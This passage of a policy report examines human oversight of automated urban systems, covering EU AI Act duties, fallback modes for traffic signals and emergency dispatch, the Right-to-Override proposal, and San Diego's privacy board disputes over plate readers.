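The two conditions don't specify how closely a system has to respond to reasons, or what to do when reasons conflict, as drivers' and pedestrians' do. The tracking condition also refers to the reasons of the people who design and deploy the system. A resident whom the police question because of a bad prediction does neither, so Haidian's city brain could closely track its owners' reasons without responding to hers.

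### What Article 14 requires

European law turns some of these ideas into duties for vendors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
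- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together the articles cover most of the six conditions, and their reference to a safe state makes them stronger than a requirement for a stop button alone. But they don't limit how many junctions or vehicles one person may oversee, and they don't protect an operator who stops a system needlessly. A court could decide that one person overseeing 1,500 vehicles is not "effective" oversight, but a city would have to wait for that ruling. Green's first objection also applies to the duty to remain aware of automation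 bias.

### Does a signal optimiser count as high-risk?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists several kinds, including systems used as safety components in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Ambulance dispatch software comes under a separate entry for emergency services.

Whether traffic-signal software is high-risk depends on what it does. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system. A platform that analyses traffic to improve its flow, but doesn't directly trigger changes, is not high-risk. If they were in the EU, the self-adjusting signals in Tongzhou would probably be high-risk, and Google's Green Light probably would not.

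A further condition could exclude many cities. The Commission reads the Act as covering such software only if the country has formally identified the road authority or operator using it as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The same controller could then count as high-risk in a capital but not in a small town, even though its errors would be just as dangerous to people crossing the road.

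The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since made the answer less certain by narrowing the meaning of "safety component". Its introduction excludes systems that the provider intends solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. A vendor could argue that its controller exists only to reduce delay, and that a separate roadside device prevents two crossing roads from getting a green light at the same time. The Commission does want the availability of such backups taken into account. A city could answer that the controller also sets how long pedestrians have to cross, which is plainly a matter of safety.

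The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) appeared two months before the new regulation and can't settle the dispute. By their own terms they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A controller that changes the lights by itself most likely counts as high-risk if its operator is a critical entity. Some older controllers may still fall outside the Act, because software that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI under it.

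The distinctions for utilities are similarly fine. AI that acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but software that only makes the network cheaper to run generally isn't. The pump software in the earlier example could be either, depending on whether its provider intended it to keep the pressure safe or only to save electricity. On the electricity grid, software that forecasts demand is not high-risk. Neither is software that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because it doesn't act by itself and the operator decides what to do.

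This last example assumes that a system is safer because a person makes the final decision, an assumption Green criticizes. The assumption is reasonable if the operator has other instruments and time to check them. If the operator has come to rely on the warnings, a missed one could still lead to a blackout, and Article 14 would not have required anyone to account for that risk when designing the software.

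None of these duties applies yet to the systems in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of what the rules will cover from 2 December 2027. Until then, European traffic engineers can't rely on Article 14 to get a stop button that leaves a junction in a safe state.

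## Fallback states and operation without the automated system

Article 14 calls for a stop button that leaves a system in a safe state, but what counts as safe depends on the service. A junction or a waterworks usually needs a fallback state, which is a simpler, tested way of running the service when the automated system stops or fails. Examples include the timetable stored in a signal controller and a dispatcher's paper forms. After a plain shutdown, nothing runs in the system's place, so if a city's permit website goes down and no counter is open, residents have to wait.

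Graceful degradation means that a service gets worse in steps as parts fail, instead of collapsing all at once. A city can have a fallback state without graceful degradation. For example, if a junction goes straight from adaptive signal control to a police officer directing traffic, a small fault disrupts drivers' journeys as much as a large one. A service can also degrade gracefully into a state that nobody has tested. A junction's detectors might fail one after another while the controller carries on with worse and worse timings, possibly without anyone noticing.

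### When stopping is safe

A lift can safely stop and wait for a mechanic, unless a passenger inside is having a heart attack.

At a road junction, the software controls the traffic lights but not the cars. If the lights freeze, one road stays green indefinitely, and drivers on the other eventually lose patience and cross on red. If the lights go dark, drivers on both roads arrive at full speed with nothing to show who goes first.

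A waterworks can stop safely for a while. If a town's reservoir holds 12,000 cubic metres of treated water and the town uses 1,000 an hour, residents won't notice a stoppage for 12 hours. After that, hydrants and hospital taps run dry, and dirty groundwater can seep into leaking pipes as the pressure falls. Stopping only part of the works can be worse. If the disinfectant pumps stop and the main pumps keep running, unsafe water starts flowing towards homes straight away.

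A fallback has to be running before the loss of automated control causes harm. A waterworks can have time for an engineer to drive in and start the pumps by hand, but a road junction has only until the next car arrives, so its fallback has to start automatically.

### The layers of a signalised junction

A modern junction can run in at least five ways. The waits below are for the same invented junction as before, with an invented figure added for local operation:

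| How the junction runs | What usually triggers it | What drivers lose | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central adaptive control | Normal operation | Nothing | 40 s |
| Stored coordinated plan | A failed link, too many failed detectors, or an operator's command | Timings that fit today's traffic | 55 s |
| Local operation | The same faults, if the operator has chosen this fallback | Coordination with the next junction | 60 s |
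| Flashing lights | Conflicting signals, or a technician's switch | Green lights | 120 s |
| Dark lights | A power cut | All signals | 120 s, or 90 s with police |

The Federal Highway Administration's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* provides sample requirements that cities can copy when they buy adaptive signals. Under these requirements, the system must stop adapting when its equipment or a communications link fails, when the number of failed detectors exceeds a limit the city has set, or when an operator orders it to. It must then switch to a time-of-day plan or to local operation, as the operator has specified, without disrupting traffic.

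The city has to work out how many detectors can fail before the controller should fall back to the fixed timetable. Suppose a junction has twelve detectors, the average wait under adaptive control is 40 seconds when all of them work, and each failure adds four seconds. With three failed, the wait is 52 seconds, which is still shorter than the timetable's 55. With four failed, it is 56, so the controller should fall back. But if the city has let the timetable go out of date and it now gives a wait of 75 seconds, adaptive control remains the better choice until nine detectors have failed.

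When McCann, an engineer at Dublin's city council, wrote *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, the city had connected more than 750 junctions to SCATS. McCann explains that central computers normally set every timing except the safety timings. If communications fail, a junction uses plans stored in its own controller or runs in isolation on its own settings. A broken link can make pedestrians wait longer, but it shouldn't leave them less time to finish crossing, because the roadside controller enforces the safety timings.

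Stored plans keep neighbouring signals coordinated only while their clocks agree to within four or five seconds. Even under the best conditions, clocks that rely on the mains supply can drift apart by one or two seconds a day, according to *Impact of Communication/Detection Degradation on Advanced Traffic Management Systems Operations* (Lin, Fabregas and colleagues, 2009). Coordination could therefore fail within two to five days of losing the central computer, unless technicians reset the clocks or satellite signals correct them.

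Lin and colleagues also simulated about 2,000 combinations of failures on two Florida roads with coordinated, but not adaptive, signals. At worst, lost communications raised the travel time along one road by 28%, from 181 seconds to 231, and failed detectors raised it by 68%, from 216 seconds to 364. When a detector fails, the controller operates as if a car were always waiting, and gives the movement that detector serves its longest green in every cycle. This wastes time on the other roads but ensures that nobody waits forever. Transport Victoria's *FAQs and further reading* describes the same default for broken pedestrian buttons in Australia.

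These failures are routine. Florida agencies with advanced signal systems told Lin and colleagues in 2008 that 10% to 20% of their junctions had a faulty detector at any given time, and that they could not reach 5% to 15% of their signals. FHWA found in interviews that agencies did not routinely check whether their signals were running as intended, so a junction could stay in a degraded state for months before anyone investigated. Graceful degradation makes this more likely, because drivers are less likely to complain about an extra 15 seconds of waiting than about dark lights. A city that wants its signals to "fail obviously", as Bainbridge recommended, needs an alarm for every drop to a lower layer.

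### The monitor that forces flashing

A traffic signal controller can fail dangerously by giving two crossing roads a green light at once. American signals have a separate device to catch this, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It checks which lamps have power and compares them with the combinations allowed at that junction. If a forbidden pair stays lit for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor cuts the controller off from the lamps and starts them flashing. It responds the same way whether the cause is a software fault or a crossed wire.

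*Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of the manual used by Caltrans, California's transport department, requires every signal to have an independent flasher and a manual switch that starts it. The lights must keep flashing even if a technician removes the controller, the monitor or both. A scheduled change to flashing has to wait for a safe point in the cycle, but the monitor can force the change at any moment.

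Other designs put the check inside the controller. In one Siemens controller, two processors each check for conflicting green signals and request a shutdown if they find any. This protects against a fault in one processor, but a separate monitor probably protects better against a fault that affects the whole controller.

The monitor does nothing if the adaptive software leaves the side street on red for 20 minutes, because no conflicting greens appear. It can't replace an engineer who checks whether the timings are sensible.

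### Flashing and dark signals

Flashing signals work only if drivers know what to do. Caltrans recommends flashing yellow on the main road, which means proceed with caution, and flashing red on the side street, which means stop and then go when the way is clear. It also allows flashing red on every approach. The Texas transport department's manual is stricter and recommends all-red flashing after any malfunction (TxDOT, *Flashing Operation*). The survey *Malfunction Flash Mode Policies and Practice* found no general guidance on which mode to use, and each American agency decides for itself.

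In theory, main-road drivers don't have to stop when a signal flashes yellow for them and red for the side street. Hunter, Jenior and colleagues, in *Mode of flashing for malfunctioning traffic signals*, studied 43 malfunctions around Atlanta, many at busy times, and saw a lot of confusion. At some junctions, more than 75% of main-road drivers going straight stopped at the flashing yellow. This removes most of the time saving, and side-street drivers can't tell whether an approaching car will stop.

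The study covers one metropolitan area and mainly examines driver behaviour rather than crash rates. Even so, it supports all-red flashing at busy junctions, because most main-road drivers may stop anyway and all-red gives everyone the same rule.

A power cut can disable a traffic signal's controller, monitor and flasher together, though batteries can delay this. *RD-EL-D2 Traffic Signal Design*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, requires a backup supply that can run the signals for at least four hours, unless the department decides that a site doesn't need one.

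When traffic lights go dark, drivers have to take turns or follow a police officer. North Carolina's transport department treats a dark or flashing signal as an all-way stop, according to Nagle Firm's *NCDOT addresses danger of traffic light malfunctions*. Officers can shorten the wait, but there are rarely enough of them. If 60 junctions go dark and a city can spare ten officers, drivers at the other 50 have to take turns.

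### What a fallback needs

A fallback has to be independent of whatever has failed. The traffic signal flasher in California still works when the controller fails, but not when mains power fails, while a police officer can direct traffic in either case. Paper dispatch forms are no use in a network failure if the only map of ambulance stations is on the network, so dispatchers should keep a printed copy.

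The fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose an emergency centre receives 50 calls an hour and has five dispatchers, each of whom can handle 12 calls an hour with the software but only six on paper. If the software fails, the centre's capacity falls from 60 calls an hour to 30, and the backlog grows by 20 calls every hour. Handling every call on paper would take nine dispatchers. A drill on a quiet morning with 25 calls an hour would not reveal the shortage.

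The dispatchers also have to know how to work on paper, which takes practice, and someone has to check that the equipment still works. A backup can fail without anyone noticing because nobody is using it. If it has a small chance λ of failing in any year, and technicians test it every T years and repair it if necessary, the share of time for which it is broken is roughly

U ≈ λT / 2

because a failure goes unnoticed for half the testing interval on average. Suppose a city has 1,000 signal monitors and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. With annual tests, about five are broken at any moment. If technicians test them every ten years, the number is about 50. The manufacturer Reno A&E recommends testing its monitors at least once a year, according to Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015).

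A good drill tests switching to the fallback, running on it for a while under a normal load, and returning to the automated system. In 1992, the London Ambulance Service's untested backup server failed to take over when it was needed.

The return to automated control is easy to overlook. For traffic signals, Caltrans specifies that after all-red flashing, the lights should show steady red for at least six seconds before the main road gets a green. The return takes more work in emergency dispatch. After eight hours of handling 50 calls an hour on paper, dispatchers have 400 records to enter, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes each. If they restart the software before entering these records, it will list ambulances as free when they are on their way to patients.

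### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that run physical equipment such as pumps and signals. Alongside recommendations on vendor contracts, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) asks operators to do several things that bear on fallbacks:

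- Make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low.
- Limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop.
- Plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in procedures for safety and incidents.

Staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so CISA suggests training them to maintain those skills and to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. This training would help a water operator whose screen shows the reading from a broken sensor, if she had a second gauge to check.

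The advice on keeping a person in the loop is hard to apply to traffic signals. If 300 junctions each change their timings every five minutes, an engineer would have to approve 3,600 changes an hour, or one a second. For AI that actively updates how equipment runs, CISA offers the more practical option of bringing in a person when a safety threshold or a second sensor shows that something is wrong. An engineer could then ignore the ordinary changes and look at the junctions where queues had passed a set length.

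Reverting to conventional automation is often better than reverting to manual control. For example, traffic signals at 300 junctions can run on stored timetables without an engineer, who couldn't time them all by hand.

The guidance is voluntary and focuses on machine learning and language models, although the agencies say it may also apply to older kinds of automation. It contains no data on whether operators who follow it have fewer or shorter outages, and its worked example of a decision to adopt AI is fictional. Operators choose their own thresholds for reverting, which for a signal controller means doing a calculation like the one above for failed detectors.

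### Cities that worked by hand

In September 2022, Suffolk County, on Long Island, disconnected its computer systems after a cyberattack. The telephones and radios still worked, so people could call for help, but for weeks emergency call-takers had to write down the details by hand. By the end of the year, the county had spent more than $5 million on investigation and recovery. That money mostly paid for dealing with the attack rather than for working on paper, and the total doesn't measure how much longer callers waited.

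St Paul, Minnesota, shut down its network in July 2025 to contain a cyberattack. Residents could still reach emergency services but could not pay city bills online. The mayor declared an emergency, and the governor sent cyber specialists from the National Guard. About two weeks later, roughly 3,500 city employees had to reset their passwords in person.

In both places, the most urgent service continued because it could run without the disconnected computers. It also helped St Paul that Ramsey County, not the city, runs the emergency call centre. Bill payments did depend on the disconnected computers, but residents could wait a few weeks to pay a water bill.

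Neither case proves that working by hand is safe. A service can answer every call and still send ambulances late. Detecting such delays would require comparing response times before, during and after the outage, and dispatchers working on paper may be too busy to record those times accurately.

### What idle reserves cost

The main objection to fallbacks is that they sit idle nearly all the time, while the city could spend the money on something residents use every day. The emergency centre that needed nine dispatchers to work on paper has five. Filling four more seats around the clock takes about 20 people, because each seat needs roughly five to cover nights, weekends and holidays. At 60,000 a year each, they would cost 1.2 million a year. If the software is down for ten hours a year, the city would pay 120,000 for each hour it needs them.

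Fallbacks can also cause disruption. If each of a city's 1,000 signal monitors wrongly switches its junction to flashing signals once every ten years, the city averages 100 needless disruptions a year. That is probably acceptable for a device that prevents drivers on two crossing roads from getting a green light together, but it might not be for one that only prevents longer queues.

A cheaper option for the emergency centre is to put life-threatening calls first. If 20 of its 50 calls an hour are life-threatening, the five dispatchers can handle all of those on paper, plus ten others. The remaining 20 callers an hour have to wait. This partial fallback costs little more than the forms and training, and it works for an outage of a few hours. After a full day, 480 callers would be waiting, and some of their problems would have become urgent. For an outage like Suffolk County's, the centre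 would also need an agreement to call in off-duty staff or borrow dispatchers from a neighbour, which is still much cheaper than paying 20 people to stand by.

A partial fallback is enough if it covers every urgent task and the other tasks can wait until the system returns or more help arrives. A permit office may need only a rule that extends every deadline by the length of the outage. A waterworks needs more because its customers can't go without drinking water, but it may not need to supply car washes.

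The same reasoning applies to signal batteries. If a battery costs 5,000 to install, equipping 500 junctions costs 2.5 million. Equipping only the 50 where unlit signals would be most dangerous, such as those on fast roads or beside tram tracks, costs 250,000. During a power cut, drivers at the other 450 would have to take turns, which is slow but tolerable on a quiet street. The city would need to review the list every few years because a school may open on a quiet street.

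## Who outside the control room may interrupt a system

A city with a good fallback can let more people order the switch to it, because a mistaken order does less harm. Operators usually give that order, but they aren't always the first to see a problem. Parents outside the new school may notice long before the engineer does that children can't cross. An elected council may also want to stop a system that its operators are happy with. Most cities let residents complain about an automated system and let the council vote on its budget, but give neither a quick way to interrupt it.

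### The Right-to-Override proposal

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out what such a power could look like for electricity networks, heating and ventilation in buildings, and traffic signals. Three kinds of people could interrupt the software, each for a limited time:

| Power | Who uses it | When | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the system itself | 4 hours |
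| Municipal pause | An official designated by the city | Fairness, accessibility or service quality has passed a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

The engineer may act before the evidence is complete if immediate harm is plausible. The official and the board must cite a measurement that is past its threshold, and a hold by the board also requires a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm. The "right to override" lets any resident ask for a pause or a hold, but only the official or the board can grant it.

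Software would track four measurements, which Mushkani calls monitors:

- **Disparity.** How much worse a designated group fares than everyone else. The threshold is a ratio of 1.2.
- **Hazard.** The predicted rate of dangerous events. The threshold is one in 10,000 hours.
- **Accessibility.** How long a designated group has been without access, for example because of a broken lift. The threshold is 30 minutes in 24 hours.
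- **Service quality.** An index with a different threshold for each service.

Mushkani offers these thresholds as illustrations, and each city would set its own after public discussion. A limit of one dangerous event in 10,000 hours allows about one every 14 months. If a city applied that limit separately to each of 300 junctions, every junction could stay just below it while the city had about five dangerous events a week.

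The monitors feed a procedure that runs each time the controller is about to act:

1. The controller works out its next action, and software updates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its threshold, the controller goes ahead.
3. If any monitor is past its threshold, a table drawn up in advance determines which of the three powers applies.
4. The system records the evidence, notifies the people concerned, and switches to the fallback for that power.
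5. A timer starts, and people begin a review.

An interrupted system may switch only to a fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic signals would switch to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a green light in every cycle and never keeps them waiting more than 60 seconds. An electricity network would rotate power cuts among districts but keep the power on for clinics and lifts.

Mushkani also proposes that the city rehearse before it switches a controller on. The controller would first run in "shadow mode", making decisions without acting on them, while staff checked the monitors and warnings. Operators and community groups would then practise an interruption together.

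### Working out the disparity ratio

For power cuts, the disparity ratio is

D = (h₁ / b₁) / (h₂ / b₂)

where h is the energy a group went without, b is the energy it would otherwise have used, group 1 is the designated group, and group 2 is everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that both groups lost the same share of their electricity.

Mushkani simulated one day of shortage on an electricity network, with customers who had medical or accessibility needs as the protected group. The ordinary controller minimised the cost of the cuts, using weights that worked against this group. The protected group lost 49.72 megawatt-hours and the other customers lost 26.78, and the disparity ratio was 5.61.

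The protected customers lost 1.86 times as much energy as the others (49.72 / 26.78). For the ratio to be 5.61, the others' demand must have been about three times as large (5.61 / 1.86 = 3.02). Under the fallback, the protected customers lost 14.22 megawatt-hours and the others lost 62.29. Dividing 14.22 by 62.29 and multiplying by 3.02 gives 0.69, the figure Mushkani reports.

The same arithmetic shows what other ways of sharing the cuts would have meant. The total is about 76.5 megawatt-hours in every row:

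| How the cuts fall | Protected customers lose | Others lose | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller (simulated) | 49.72 | 26.78 | 5.61 |
| At the 1.2 threshold (calculated) | 21.7 | 54.8 | 1.20 |
| Equal shares of demand (calculated) | 19.0 | 57.5 | 1.00 |
| Fallback (simulated) | 14.22 | 62.29 | 0.69 |

The fallback ends the unfairness, but it also gives the protected customers priority. The others now lose 1.45 times as large a share of their electricity as the protected customers do (1 / 0.69), which would trigger another override if they were the designated group. A city may well want this, because a person on a ventilator needs power more than someone with a full freezer. But it should decide openly who comes first when it chooses the fallback.

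### The heating and traffic simulations

In the heating simulation, older people used a community centre until 10 p.m., but the software turned the heating down at 8 p.m. When staff could tell the system that people were still there, the visitors avoided two hours of discomfort. The building used 77 kilowatt-hours (1.1%) more that day.

The traffic simulation covered a grid of 16 junctions. The override came into effect when the median wait for pedestrians near sensitive places passed 60 seconds, or when buses became too irregular:

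| | Ordinary controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Mean deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The average pedestrian saved about 48 seconds and the average vehicle lost six. If each vehicle carries one person, people save time overall as long as there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles. Many city streets would meet that condition, though a main road on the edge of town might not.

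### What the simulations leave out

These simulations use only synthetic data. Mushkani consulted city staff and organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing, who helped choose the monitors and fallbacks but did not endorse any of the thresholds. He presents the results as relative effects, not forecasts for a real city.

A more serious limitation is that the simulations of power cuts and traffic did not test a human override. The program switched to another way of running the service once a monitor passed its threshold, so the simulations left out human delays, such as an official hesitating or a board failing to agree on a meeting date. The improvements came from replacing a controller that did not account for pedestrians or disadvantaged protected customers with one that took their needs into account. A city could get the same improvements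 by changing the controller's objective before switching the system on.

In the traffic simulation, that would clearly be the better choice. The ordinary controller produced a median wait of about 90 seconds, above the 60-second threshold, so a city that paused it for 72 hours and restarted it unchanged would soon have to pause it again. An override makes more sense for situations the designers didn't foresee. The heating simulation comes closest to this, because staff had information that the software lacked, but a link to the centre's booking calendar might have solved that problem too.

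Mushkani also offers a short proof that the fallback keeps disparity below the threshold. It assumes that the fallback respects the limit at every moment, and concludes that the total over any period must respect it too. This doesn't follow if the two groups use electricity at different times. Suppose the fallback cuts both groups by exactly the same percentage in each of two hours:

| | Protected demand | Others' demand | Cut | Protected customers lose | Others lose |
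|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 80 | 20 | 40% | 32 | 8 |
| Midday | 20 | 80 | 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Both hours | 100 | 100 | | 34 | 16 |

The ratio is 1 in each hour but 2.1 over the two hours combined. The proof holds if the two groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise, a city could set the limit on the running total. Either way, the guarantee applies only while the fallback is running, so it doesn't protect anyone before the override begins or after it ends.

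Mushkani acknowledges that a real scheme would have to prevent people from using overrides strategically, but does not say how. The proposal sets no limit on renewals, so a residents' association could request one hold after another to keep through traffic off its street. An operator could adjust a controller until its disparity ratio was 1.19, so that nobody had grounds to stop it.

A field trial would have to separate the effect of the override from the effect of the better objective. Suppose a city has 12 similar districts. Four keep the ordinary controller, four get a controller that counts pedestrians from the start, and four keep the ordinary controller but give an official and a board the power to interrupt it. If the districts with the override do no better than those with the pedestrian-counting controller, the city hardly needs the board for this purpose.

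The trial should measure how long the harm lasts before anyone stops it, who files requests, and what happens when a hold runs out. It should also count false alarms. If a city monitors 20 districts and each passes the threshold by chance on one day in 100, the city will get 73 false alarms a year. If each causes a 72-hour pause, at least one district will be on its fallback unnecessarily about 45% of the time.

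### San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board

Civic boards already exist, but they usually have much weaker powers. San Diego's surveillance technology ordinance took effect in September 2022, after the dispute over the city's first camera-equipped streetlights. It requires city departments to disclose their surveillance tools and describe their effects. A volunteer Privacy Advisory Board reviews each tool, and the city council decides.

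The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's first case was the police plan to put 500 cameras and licence plate readers on streetlights. In a draft memo for the vote, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the board complained that the police had not named the camera vendor until 30 May 2023 and still had not named the plate reader vendor. It also said the police had offered no measure of success and had not explained why they rejected alternatives. The board questioned the choice of locations because the district with the second-lowest number of crimes in 2022 was to get the third-highest number of devices, although the police said they had looked mainly at violent crime.

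On 22 June 2023, all six members present voted to recommend rejecting the plan, according to La Jolla Light's *Pitch for smart streetlights from San Diego police gets resounding 'no'* (2023). The vote was not binding, and in August the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 6 to 3. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* reports that the majority argued the city had followed its surveillance policy and that the policy was working as intended. The review had become a reason to approve the plan that the reviewers rejected. Green's warning that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable seems to apply even when the overseers object.

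Two years later, the San Diego council again went against the advice of its Privacy Advisory Board. In *PAB Review and Recommendation*, dated 5 November 2025, the board advised the council to stop using the plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report. A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice, according to KPBS (2025), and in December the full council let the police continue using the readers.

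The council withdrew its approval in November 2026, nearly three and a half years after the board's first vote. KPBS attributes the change to national attention to misuse of such systems, lawsuits over alleged false matches, and the news that police had tracked one of their own officers. Immigration enforcement was also a factor. KPBS's *Councilman Whitburn calls for removal of Flock cameras after repeated support* (2026) reports that Stephen Whitburn, a councilman who had repeatedly supported the readers, changed his mind because residents feared that immigration agents would use them.

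The ordinance still helped because it requires the city to review its permission for each technology every year. The council could therefore end the police's use of the readers without passing a new law, and its president brought the review forward from December. Ending the use required five votes, or six to override a veto by the mayor. The mayor decided against a veto after a sixth member publicly turned against the readers.

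San Diego's advisory board was right to worry about data sharing. In 2023, one of its members, Pegah Parsi, complained that nobody knew how the vendor would share data with other law enforcement agencies, according to KPBS's *San Diego advisory board says 'no' to streetlight camera plan* (2023). The city later left its plate-reader database open to federal and out-of-state agencies for months. The police chief called this "an honest miss" and said that nobody had used the data for immigration cases, according to KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026).

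A hold like the one Mushkani proposes might not have helped the board in 2023, even if it had covered police cameras. Placing a hold requires citing a monitor that is past its threshold, and the police had given the board nothing to measure. A board that can interrupt a system therefore also needs the power to demand information about it.

### Other ways to object

Oakland, San Francisco and Portland also have policies on surveillance technology, according to Cities Today. Councils with this kind of control can restrict a system without ending it. San José's council kept its 474 plate readers but cut the time police could store the data from a year to 30 days, and banned cameras outside sites such as abortion clinics and places of worship, according to *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers*.

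Residents can also go to court. In September 2026, a local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union asked a judge to order San Diego to stop using its plate readers, remove the cameras and delete the data. A court order is binding, unlike a board's advice, but a lawsuit can take years. The council acted on the readers two months after this lawsuit began.

A public algorithm register informs residents but gives them no power to interrupt a system. Amsterdam and Helsinki both opened one in 2020. A typical entry describes a system's purpose, the data it uses, how people oversee it, and whom to contact. One of Amsterdam's first entries covered software that checks whether drivers have paid for parking. A parent who wants to know why children wait so long at a crossing could learn a lot from an entry that gave the signal controller's objective, its minimum crossing time and the name of the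 engineer responsible. But officials write the entries, and a resident who finds a bad objective still has to persuade someone to change it.

Researchers in human-computer interaction have a broader idea called contestability by design. It means building ways to dispute a system into the system itself and its development, so that people don't have to wait for a bad decision and then appeal. For *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) made a concept video about a city vehicle that collects street images and that residents can challenge. They showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city.

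The civil servants saw three main difficulties. The residents who take part may not represent everyone affected. New ways of objecting have to fit with a city's existing elections, councils and complaint procedures. The city also needs staff who can act on objections, which is hard if a vendor built the system. The study helps identify obstacles, but the car was fictional and no resident contested anything, so it can't show whether contestability leads to better decisions.

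### Should outsiders be able to stop a system?

The best argument for civic override is that the people a system harms often know things its operators don't. If traffic signals count only vehicles, operators can't see on their screens that children are waiting to cross. Operators may also have reasons to keep a system running, such as a target for keeping manual interventions low or having recommended the purchase themselves. Errors also harm some people more than others. Mitchelle Woodson, the legal director of a San Diego nonprofit, told KPBS that when a plate reader makes a mistake, "it is our people who end up at gunpoint". She was speaking about neighbourhoods such as City Heights and Barrio Logan.

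That argument supports listening to residents, which operators could do by collecting complaints and acting on them. The case for also letting residents stop a system is that a city can ignore advice without consequence, whereas a hold forces it to respond. San Diego listened to its board but set the board's advice aside twice.

One objection to letting an outside board interrupt a system is delay. If a board puts a junction with 15,000 vehicles a day back on its old timetable for 30 days, and each vehicle loses 15 seconds, drivers lose 1,875 hours in total. If the complaint was mistaken, nobody gains anything. Reviews can also be slow before any system is stopped. San Diego's ordinance originally gave the city one year to review its existing technologies. More than 300 of them needed review, and in 2023 the council had to extend the deadline to September 2026, according to StateScoop. The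 board took about two months to review its first case. At that pace, reviewing 300 technologies one at a time would take 50 years. A city has to group similar tools together and closely review only the few that could do serious harm.

Another objection is that a small group may capture the board. Filing a request takes time and some knowledge of how the city works, so better-off neighbourhoods may file more. A hold that pushes traffic off one street sends it down another, where people may never have heard of the board. Requiring a measured threshold makes capture harder, but someone still has to choose what to measure and which groups to protect.

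Public discussion may not settle those choices. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 Montréal residents rate and rank images of streets. Structured discussion brought their views closer on some criteria but did not remove their disagreements. Some residents will probably never accept a threshold such as 1.2.

The third objection is that board members lack expertise. A volunteer can't judge whether a water main will survive a change in pressure. Mushkani's proposal answers this well, because the board decides only whether to interrupt the system, while engineers decide in advance what will replace it. Volunteers can also know more than officials expect. San Diego's draft memo discussed the encryption of the camera data, although it criticised TLS 1.2, a protocol still widely accepted when properly configured. Experts on a board can make mistakes too, which is a reason to keep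 holds short.

A permanent veto for San Diego's privacy board would also be hard to justify on democratic grounds. Voters elected the city council but not the board, so the council was entitled to decide that solving crimes mattered more than the board's concerns, even if it decided badly.

A hold that the council can lift by a public vote would avoid most of this problem. In San Diego, it would have turned off the plate readers for about five weeks, from the board's recommendation on 5 November 2025 until the council's vote in December. By the police's count, the readers helped solve 941 cases in about three years, so a five-week hold might have affected around 30. The council would probably have voted to switch them back on, but it would first have had to answer the board's objections in public.

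The harm from a mistaken hold depends on what the city can use in the meantime. San Diego's streetlights stay lit without their cameras, and running a junction on a current timetable delays traffic somewhat, so a board could reasonably put either system on hold. Returning ambulance dispatch to paper for 30 days could lead to deaths, so a board there should be able to require a change in the software's limits or a council vote, but not a shutdown. If a water main is about to burst, only the operator can act in time, and residents can give their views when the city decides what controls the operator should have.

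## Contracts, standards and laws that keep replacement possible

A civic board can suspend a bad system for 30 days, but if the city can't replace it, the system will probably resume when the suspension ends. Whether the city can do so depends largely on what officials agreed with the vendor years earlier, when the system was new and few people were thinking about replacing it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

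The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to build on wild land when it can't undo the building and will know more about the land's value later. Their argument also applies to a city that is about to sign a long contract:

1. The city doesn't know yet whether the system will suit it, but it will find out by using it.
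2. If the city can still leave, it can act on what it learns. Otherwise it learns too late.
3. A calculation that treats the decision as final leaves out this advantage, so it undervalues the choice that the city can reverse.

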